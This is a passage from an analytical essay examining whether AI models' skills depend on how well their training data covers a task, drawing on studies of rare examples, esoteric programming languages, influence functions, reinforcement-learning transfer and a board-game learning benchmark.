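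These results limit what a model could learn by training on real-world records. If a workplace log mentions a customer's unusual requirement once, training on the log probably won't teach the model that requirement. Giving the model the log to read is more promising, since Kandpal and colleagues found that looking up documents makes a model depend much less on its training data.

### Adding rare examples on purpose

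In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) directly controlled how often models saw a task in pretraining. They invented two small tasks that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain: comparing symbols by a hidden order, and adding them with a total that wraps round, as on a clock. They mixed examples into the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, at rates from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Over some 50,000 batches, the lowest rate amounts to about 5,000 examples.

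The models learned the comparison task in order of frequency, and only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They were tested on symbol pairs that the researchers had held back from training, so their success shows that they had learned the task and not just memorised examples. Difficulty can't explain the effect of frequency here, because the task was identical in every run.

Huang and colleagues explain the role of size with a simplified model in which each task consists of features. A feature's usefulness is

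u = (frequency of the task) × (importance of the feature to the task)

A network with room for N features keeps the N most useful. A small network may briefly learn a rare feature, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before the next example arrives. A larger network has enough room for the common tasks, so it retains more of the rare feature. As this explanation predicts, longer gaps between examples made learning worse even when the total number of examples stayed the same. Models that received 100 examples in one batch out of every 100 ended with a higher loss than models that received one example in every batch.

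The simple power-law theory assumed that a skill must appear a fixed number of times in the training data to be learned. In these experiments, the number depended on the model's size and on how the appearances were spaced, so changing either could help when records are few. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. But their largest model is far smaller than a frontier model, and their tasks are much simpler than those in a real job.

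Repeating examples isn't always the best use of a limited training set. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) varied the share of examples that a model saw exactly once. The models proposed chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Increasing the share of examples seen once led to more discoveries in both fields.

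Their explanation starts from a standard statistical estimate. If 300 of 1,000 observations are one-offs, the chance that the next observation will be something new is about 30%. A well-calibrated model trained on such data gives similar weight to things it hasn't seen, and some of them are true. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected probability that the model puts on unseen truths is at most

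β × (share of one-offs + calibration error + sampling error)

where β is the highest chance that any plausible candidate is true. The false candidates get the rest, so a model that makes more discoveries this way also makes more false statements.

Facts such as Dante's birthplace follow no rule, so a model can learn them only from documents that state them. Chemical formulas and gene regulation follow patterns, so a single example can also help a model with other cases. Most professional skills probably involve both kinds of knowledge.

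### The same task in an unfamiliar setting

To test skills, researchers keep a task's logic but change a detail to make the task unusual. They might ask for addition in base nine, where 27 + 62 is 100, not 89. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) cite several papers from 2022 to 2024 on how brittle models' reasoning is. They say all of these papers found that the reasoning depends on how often similar problems appear in the training data. The models in those papers are now very old, so tests with rare programming languages are more informative about current models.

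*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asked five models to solve the same 80 problems in ordinary programming languages and in five languages invented as puzzles or jokes. For example, Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. The prompts included the documentation for each language. The table shows how many GitHub repositories are tagged with each language and the best score any model achieved with any of five prompting methods.

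| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. The models solved none of the medium or harder problems in the rare languages.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop in scores from Python mainly to unfamiliarity, but they also say the languages are hard by design. Design seems to matter a lot in their results, since Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace or Brainfuck but the highest score of the five. A good Python programmer would also struggle to write a sorting program in Brainfuck, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

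*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares programming languages by how much code exists for them. On its hardest benchmark, four models solved 59–89% of problems in languages with plentiful code, 27–84% in languages with little, and 0–1% in languages with almost none. The first two ranges overlap heavily, so moderate rarity may lower a good model's score very little. This may be because languages that researchers often call low-resource, such as Lua and R, have long histories and still appear in training data, as *CangjieBench* (2026) points out. The sharp fall to 0–1% would be expected if a model needs some minimum number of examples.

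#### Supplying what is missing

FORM is a language that physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that on a set of 100 instructions, no model could write a valid FORM program without documentation, not even one with 756 billion weights. After fine-tuning on FORM code, a model with 8 billion weights clearly beat much larger models on one test set and part of another, even though only the larger models had the documentation. The samples in the other two sets were too small to separate the models. This is fairly direct evidence that a lack of data was the problem, since training on FORM code helped more than a large increase in size.

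Even so, three of the large models completed 37–47% of a different set of FORM problems without documentation. These problems were self-contained, closer to ordinary symbolic programming, and less dependent on FORM's idioms. The models could apparently apply general programming skill to FORM but could not handle its particular conventions.

A model can also fill such a gap without further training. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) gave an agent the documentation for Cangjie, a new general-purpose language from Huawei, and let it explore and check its guesses by running code. This worked significantly better than fine-tuning or only retrieving relevant pages. The approach depends on clear documentation and an environment that returns useful error messages.

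Scores rose most when researchers gave agents a programmer's usual tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let six agents edit files and run programs in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. The same model had scored at most 11.2% on any of these languages in the earlier test. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and the weaker Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

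For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two best agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. They ran the output and corrected the generator until the tests passed. When the researchers forbade this, scores fell by as much as 63 points. So the agents were still weak at writing a rare language directly, but a strong model could make up for it with its skill in a common one.

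The agents' success weakens the claim that rare skills need their own training data, at least where a model can check its work quickly. An interpreter runs a program in seconds and shows where it went wrong. Someone handling an unusual insurance claim may wait months to find out whether the decision was right, and there may be no equivalent of Python to translate from. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence about such work.

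People also use "low-resource" for human languages with little text. Aijaz and colleagues asked for each of their facts in both Arabic and English. Gemma 4 31B reliably answered 12.9% correctly in Arabic and 17.0% in English, even though the facts came from Arabic articles. The gap is modest, and the test is mild because Arabic has far more text than most languages. Still, it shows that some facts a model has learned are easier to retrieve in one language than in another.

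### Tracing a skill to its examples

In frequency studies, researchers count how often something appears in the training data and check whether that affects performance. Tracing instead starts with a model's answer and estimates which training documents made that answer more likely. The exact method would be to delete a document, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing that for millions of documents would take too much computation, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining.

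Suppose the trained weights θ minimise the average loss over N documents, and give one document x a small extra weight ε. The new weights minimise

(1/N)·Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε·L(x, θ)

At a minimum the total gradient is zero. The extra term adds ε∇L(x), so the weights have to move until the gradient is zero again. How far depends on the Hessian H, a table of how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For small ε, this gives

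dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

If f measures the model's answer, for example by its log-probability, the chain rule gives the document's influence on that answer:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The first factor is how sensitive the answer is to each weight, and the last is the direction in which the document moves the weights. A document has a large influence if it moves the weights the answer depends on. Deleting the document corresponds to ε = −1/N.

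For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it, for instance by treating the layers as independent. Ruis and colleagues checked their version by removing the most influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

They then scored 5 million pretraining documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Half of the 80 questions asked for facts, and the rest required two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation.

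Answers to factual questions depended on documents specific to each question. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared in those top documents, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with other slope problems too, and many of the top documents showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code, with different numbers. Each document also had less influence on the reasoning answers, relative to the amount of information in those answers, so they depended on a broader range of text.

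This suggests that training data needs to show each procedure but not every case where it applies. If the same is true of professional work, a developer could cover a field with far fewer records than the field has situations. The records would still need to show the procedure, which many finished documents don't.

The evidence is narrow, though. The questions were easy, and the researchers chose reasoning tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. They found shared influence only within each kind of problem, so the results don't show that learning to calculate slopes helps with anything else. The 5 million documents are also only a small sample of the pretraining data.

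*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces working parts inside a model to training examples, then changes the data to check whether those examples affect how the parts form. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the most influential examples from earlier training may not be the best ones to train on next. For example, a model that has already learned to calculate slopes might gain little from more slope problems, even if the first ones helped a lot.

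### Comparing fields of work

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* applies the same reasoning to whole fields, arguing that models are stronger in code and mathematics than in laboratory science because code and mathematics have more available records. Von Werra adds that early models were good at recipes, gift ideas and adverts but poor at coding, even though the web already contained some code. He thinks there was too little good material and developers hadn't yet cleaned it well. So the amount of text in a field is a poor measure of its useful data.

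Finding three fields in the expected order is weak evidence, because the fields also differ in how easy their work is to check and how much effort developers have put into them. Mathematics also fits the pattern less well than it seems to, because its public record is much smaller than that of code, yet AI has recently solved famous open problems in it.

Tests that span many occupations could help, but not if they report only an overall score. In Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a set of 122 office tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score between 71% and 75%, yet even the best result leaves more than half of the tasks unsolved, so models are still far from doing such work reliably. Testing the data explanation would require scores for each occupation, an estimate of the usable records in each, and a separate rating of how easily someone can check the work. If occupations with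 few records did badly even when the work was easy to check, that would be evidence for the explanation.

Robotics is the clearest apparent exception, because the web contains very little data on controlling robots. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models' progress in robotics came from "much more general scaling" and not from a concerted effort to improve at robotics. Some of that progress may be progress in programming, since a model can control a robot by writing software for it. Import AI also describes a startup called Sunday, which scales up pretraining and then tunes its robot's model on a small amount of its own high-quality data. If this approach works more widely, fields with few records would still need some data of their own, but far less than their difference from ordinary training data suggests.

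## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning transfers to untrained tasks

Developers can't build a practice environment for every job. If reinforcement learning on some tasks also improves a model at others, developers may not need separate data for each skill. Otherwise, someone has to record or invent tasks for each field. Researchers have studied this in open models by training on one kind of task and testing on others.

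### Whether RL adds skills or selects among them

A typical RL method compares each attempt's score with the average score of the model's attempts at the same task. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences, and the updated model then tries again.

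Because RL can only reinforce the model's own attempts, some researchers argue that it just selects among answers the model could already produce. If they are right, RL can't supply a skill that earlier training left out, which strengthens the claim that AI progress comes from training data.

To test this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves A, and solves B with probability 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, so its pass@256 is nearly 100%, while the RL model's is 50%.

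In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in open models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

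The original model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved on fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Unlike the models trained with RL, a student trained on R1's solutions did better than its own base model across the range of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. So text from a stronger model could add something that RL on a model's own attempts did not.

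However, a high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. Learning to select the right answers can also amount to a new skill when a task has many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 70% of the time, and RL on short tasks raises this to 98%. If errors are independent, its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from about 2 in 100 million to 36%. The original model could do every step, but it couldn't have completed the whole task in any realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that a model answers in a single response, and they suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

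Other work disputes that the limit is general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its base model's reasoning if the training problems follow a planned order, or curriculum. The large gains on unseen combinations in *RL Grokking Recipe*'s bouncing-object experiment are also hard to explain as pure selection. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026), RL on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds gave a higher pass@10 on programming than RL on 25,000 real programming problems. The range of problems a model can still solve after RL therefore depends partly on the variety of its training tasks.

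These results are compatible if RL mostly makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do and, with suitable practice, teaches it to combine them. The model would then still need examples from somewhere else to learn a step it can't do at all.

### Training on one field and testing on others

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released models trained with RL to their versions from before that training. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medical, legal and financial questions. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. The median model also lost about 2.5 points elsewhere, so a few bad cases don't explain the decline. But eight of the 18 models got worse even in the fields they had trained on, which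 suggests some of the training was poor.

Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a different field, with the same settings. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics but lost 1.8 points on the other two fields together, because its improvement in programming didn't make up for its decline on knowledge questions. The programming copy also got worse on knowledge questions. The knowledge copy improved at mathematics but got worse in its own field, so the experiment couldn't test whether improvement in that field would transfer.

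The result depends somewhat on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the model gained 6.5 points on mathematics and a small but statistically significant 1.4 points on other tasks.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about RL. They tested more than 20 reasoning-tuned models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other tasks. Gains from RL transferred better than gains from supervised fine-tuning. To check whether the method caused the difference, the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with RL and the other to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

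| Average score on four tests | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation badly damaged its ability to hold a conversation about a text and follow instructions. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether a model trains on text it wrote itself, regardless of whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. Training on its own text changes a model less because the model was already likely to produce that text. Part of RL's advantage therefore comes from doing less damage to existing skills rather than from teaching skills that transfer.

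The measured improvement in other reasoning also depends heavily on one test. Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index as

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The RL model's index for other reasoning is about 80. Most of that comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of over 500%. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15. The imitation model improved just as much on ACPBench. The starting score may have been low partly because the raw pretrained model hadn't yet learned to give answers in the expected form.

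The different starting models may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Huan and colleagues started with a raw model, which almost any post-training can make better at answering questions. Hu and colleagues started with models that had already had some post-training, so that easy improvement was gone. The medical and legal tests Hu and colleagues used also require facts that a model can't learn from mathematics problems.

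### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent has to learn how its surroundings work as well as how to reason. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. WebShop is an online shop, SearchQA gives the agent a search engine for answering questions, TextCraft is a crafting game, ALFWorld is a household, and BabyAI is a grid world. These are the results for the model with 7 billion weights, in percentage points:

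| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere, which suggests that skill depends on the training distribution. Transfer within an environment was strong. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the score on its harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

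Habits learned on one task can help or hurt performance on another. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. A model trained for office work in a simulated workplace could likewise come to depend on conveniences that real workplaces lack.

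Training in several environments helped. An agent that learned WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly more than one trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop performance barely dropped. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on them together.

Training in a less realistic environment can sometimes work better. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than the more lifelike ALFWorld did. The amount of information the environment shows the agent and the amount of planning it requires mattered more than realism. The paper also found that supervised fine-tuning before RL helps prevent forgetting but weakens generalisation to fields missing from the fine-tuning data. If these results hold for larger models, a developer without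 records of a job could get some benefit from training in environments that look nothing like it.

Surge AI reports larger transfer, but it sells RL environments and so has an interest in the result. It trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights on long office tasks, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RL. The model gained 17.3 points on tasks held back from the training collection, and 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three outside benchmarks of tool use. The 9.6-point gain was on Toolathlon, whose name is part of the training collection's name, so the two are probably similar. Even the smallest outside gain was a fifth of the gain on the held-back tasks, compared with about a twelfth in the experiment by Xi and colleagues.

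Some of the transfer may come from general work habits that the model learned during RL. Surge AI reports that before RL, the model often read the right files and worked out the right evidence but never wrote the file that the task asked for. After RL, it finished the job and also began to make independent tool calls together. Both habits are useful in almost any office task. Surge AI also found that most tasks were too hard to start RL on directly, so it fine-tuned the model first. With pass-or-fail grading, 16.8% of tasks produced any reward in four attempts. Partial credit raised this to 82.7%.

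### Practice questions and test questions

Developers usually test a model on questions that it has not trained on. If it does well, they take this as evidence that it learned a skill and didn't just memorise answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much this tells them. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's practice set and another directly on its test set, then gave both copies the test. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

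gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on practice questions) / score after training on the test

For RL, the gap was close to zero. The table gives percentage scores for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights.

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on practice set | RL on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
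| HeadQA, healthcare questions | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave very different results. On MATH, a copy of the model trained to imitate worked solutions from the practice set scored 42.0%, while one trained on the test questions scored 64.2%. Both scored below the original model's 68.8%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the practice and test sets are too alike for the test to measure generalisation, but the gap between training on one and training on the other could also be small because RL is bad at memorising. The model got five attempts at each question in each of five passes through the data, and was told only whether each answer was right. If all 25 attempts failed, it never learned the correct answer, even when it trained on the test itself. So the small gap shows that RL gains don't come from remembered answers, but it's weaker evidence that the two sets are nearly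 identical.

RL also needed few questions. With a tenth of the MATH practice set, the model scored 73.6%, almost as high as with the full set. This would make sense if RL mainly brings out skills the model already has.

Further tests showed that the gains shrink as problems become less similar to the training problems. Chen and colleagues grouped about 45,000 problems by meaning, trained on 2,000 from the centre of one group, and tested at increasing distances from that centre. The 7-billion-weight model gained 7.25 points on the closest problems and 5 points at medium distance, but lost 2.5 points on the farthest. Each distance had only 80 problems, so the loss is just two problems and could be chance.

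Chen and colleagues also changed the rules of some problems, for example by redefining the order of arithmetic operations. After RL on MATH, the model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on the altered ones, where its errors often came from using the normal rule. The researchers don't give the original model's score on the altered problems, so RL may not have caused this weakness.

A gain after training on a benchmark's practice questions is therefore real but may be narrow. RL on HeadQA's own practice questions raised the score by 23 points, whereas the mathematics training by Huan and colleagues raised it by 2.6, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models. A developer who buys RL environments that resemble a popular benchmark could get a large increase on that benchmark without seeing any test questions, and users whose work is different might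 notice little improvement. Gains on a test that someone else designed, in a field the developer didn't train on, are much better evidence of general skill.

### Whether variety brings generalisation

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect narrow gains to continue. Late in pretraining, each token gives a model roughly 3 bits of new information. An RL attempt with a pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit, however long it is. If the chance of success is p, the expected information is

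H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The pass-or-fail result of an attempt carries 1 bit of information if the model's chance of success is 50%, and about 0.08 bits if it is 1%. An attempt of a million tokens therefore gives the model less than a millionth as much information per token as pretraining does. The essay suggests that RL will make models very good at the tasks they are trained on but improve them at fewer other tasks. It cites DeepMind's game-playing systems, which became superhuman at one Atari game but were usually harder to train on another afterwards.

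The calculation gives an upper limit on information but doesn't measure how useful that information is. The essay acknowledges this and notes that grades for partial success could provide more than one bit. If RL selects among habits the model already has, a few bits could have a large effect. Choosing one of 1,000 possible habits takes only ten bits, and a habit such as checking an answer before submitting it helps with many tasks.

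Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects RL to generalise once the tasks are varied enough. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that early language models did the same. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised badly to other text. GPT-2 trained on a broad selection of web pages and began to do things it hadn't been trained for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line. He thinks RL also started narrow, with mathematics contests, and is now broadening. He said Anthropic doesn't build environments to cover every skill, "just as we don't do that within pre-training".

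Patel asked why companies still teach models to use particular products such as Slack if general learning is close. Amodei answered only for Anthropic. Buying many environments fits either view, since a developer would do it to cover individual skills or to get enough variety for generalisation. Amodei also said that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements.

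Several groups have tested the effect of varying the training environments. *RLVE* (2025) trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with automatically checked answers. Models trained on more environments consistently did better on environments held out of training. Since a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the improvement came from variety and not just from more data.

*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combined environments into larger ones, as other groups have done with single problems. Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. With combined environments, one model's average on six outside benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 51.3, and another's rose from 58.8 to 61.1. A developer may need fewer original environments than the number of situations it wants to cover, but gains of two or three points are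 much smaller than the jump Amodei describes.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that performance improves with the logarithm of the number of environments, but the gains level off quickly if the environments are too similar. Under a logarithmic rule, going from 300 environments to 90,000 would only double the gain over training on a single environment. The rule comes from collections of a few hundred environments, so it may not hold at 90,000.

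It is also unclear what counts as variety. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three ways to add data: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and environments with new rules. The rules include which actions are available, how the environment responds and what the agent can see. They argue that an agent learns to adapt only from environments with new rules, which would explain why the BabyAI agent did so badly in the shop. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a fourth kind, variety in the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.

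*Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared ways to use the same data budget, though it trained models on a teacher's solutions rather than with RL. Training on the starting set of 17,558 environments, with one request each, gave a score of 53.2 on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Doubling the number of environments raised this to 56.0, while adding a second request or a second solution for each raised it only to 53.8 or 53.9. The advantage is small, and the paper lists 3.3 beside the best score, probably as its margin of error.

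Tasks and environments are also hard to vary separately. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries this by placing the same 10,240 tasks in different sets of environments. But a task has to make sense in its environment, and only 41% of the possible pairings work for web tasks, compared with 78% for mathematics and code. The quality of the environments matters as well as their number. With the number fixed at 100, *Envs-FORGE* (2026) beat the best alternative way of making environments by 1.3 to 2.4 points on three benchmarks.

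### Applying these results to frontier models

In most of these experiments on public models, where the researchers know which tasks they left out of RL, training on a narrow set of tasks mainly improved performance on those tasks, with some transfer to tasks that use similar methods. This pattern held across several RL algorithms and for models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, so it probably doesn't disappear completely in larger ones.

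The amount of transfer is much less certain. Frontier developers start with far stronger models and probably use many more environments. *EnvSched* (2026) lists open collections with 85, 191 and 1,000 environments. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes RL for Qwen3.5 as "scaled across million-agent environments", which could refer to the number of environments or the number of agents running in them. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5*, the team credits the model's improvement to more varied and difficult environments, not to training for individual benchmarks. But the team also trained the model on more data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from variety.

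More varied RL should increase transfer, but larger models may not. Within the model families that Hu and colleagues tested, gains in the trained field grew faster with model size than gains in other fields. However, they tested few large models, and all their models had far less varied RL than a frontier model probably gets. The public results therefore neither rule out nor demonstrate the kind of generalisation Amodei expects.

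A developer could settle much of this by training two copies of a frontier model at equal cost, one with all its environments and one with every accounting environment replaced by tasks from other fields. If the second copy did nearly as well on real accounting work, accounting would not need its own RL data. A much worse result would show how much that data helps.

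## Tests on unfamiliar tasks, and discoveries made by AI

Outsiders can't remove a subject such as accounting from a frontier model's training data, but they can test the finished model on a task that the data probably didn't cover. If the model does badly and practice doesn't help, that supports the view that a model's skill depends on what its training data covers. Success is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the model on something similar without disclosing it.

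### A board game that models couldn't learn

Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, up to 30 times in a row. It chose the game because few people know it, it needs little spatial reasoning, and a person may need dozens of playthroughs to master it. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and they could keep notes. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count.

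In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an experienced player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

Most of the models' tactical mistakes involved fatigue. When a player takes fatigue, cards leave the top of the deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 and allows about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which allowed fewer than eight. The models also tried few different decks, although a player may be able to score twice as much with the best deck as with the worst.

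Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Epoch AI took the results as evidence that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". That claim is broader than the experiment supports. The flat scores show that these models couldn't turn experience into better play. Epoch AI considers it plausible that training on similar games would help, but didn't test this. The first guide gave the models good advice, but they improved only slightly and still played badly, which suggests that missing information was only part of the problem. Scores had risen modestly over the previous year because newer models started from a higher level. Unless developers had been training on games like this one, some of the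 newer models' general training must have carried over.

### One powerful card

The July comparison relied on a single expert, so Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play the same version through a text interface. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, they earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. They had ten playthroughs, and the better of the last two counted, as it now did for the models. Two people dropped out. The other 13 came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and had varying experience of the game, so they don't represent ordinary beginners.

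OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored far higher than earlier models. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the benchmark researcher's reports. The card lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had played the card but hadn't worked out how to exploit it. The best human participant had also used the card.

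The web has little useful advice on playing this version well, so Astra probably worked out the strategy itself. The poor scores in July therefore reflected weaknesses in those particular models, which a better model could overcome without much text about the game. But a perfect score doesn't show that Astra learned from practice, because a model that reasons well might see how strong the card is the first time it reads the card list.

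Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure skill at the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. The ban did not significantly affect the performance of several other frontier models. Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best.

### Measuring the gain from practice

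To separate learning from a strong start, Epoch AI calculates a learning score:

learning score = (best of two scored playthroughs after eight practice ones) − (best of two playthroughs with no practice)

The two terms come from separate runs. In July, the scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three. Ou reports the most recent results in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, and identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's earlier gain of five objectives, unless Ou leaves out that gain because it came from a particular setting.

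The comparison with people is approximate. Nobody can make a person forget the game, so Epoch AI measures a person's learning as their score on the last two playthroughs minus their score on the first two. People knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which may have lowered their early scores and made them seem to learn more.

The setup also affects what a model can learn. When an agent's input fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened earlier, at 250,000 tokens, a gain of nearly three objectives and about as much as the first strategy guide added. Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. It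 suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI refused because it considers good note-taking part of the skill it is measuring.

The models' weights don't change during these runs, so the gains come from notes and summaries rather than further training. This weakens the claim that a developer must collect data for every task. But developers may have taught the newer models to keep useful notes by training them on other long tasks, in which case the ability to learn also depends on training data. A fair test would compare the learning scores of two models whose training differed only in whether it included long tasks.

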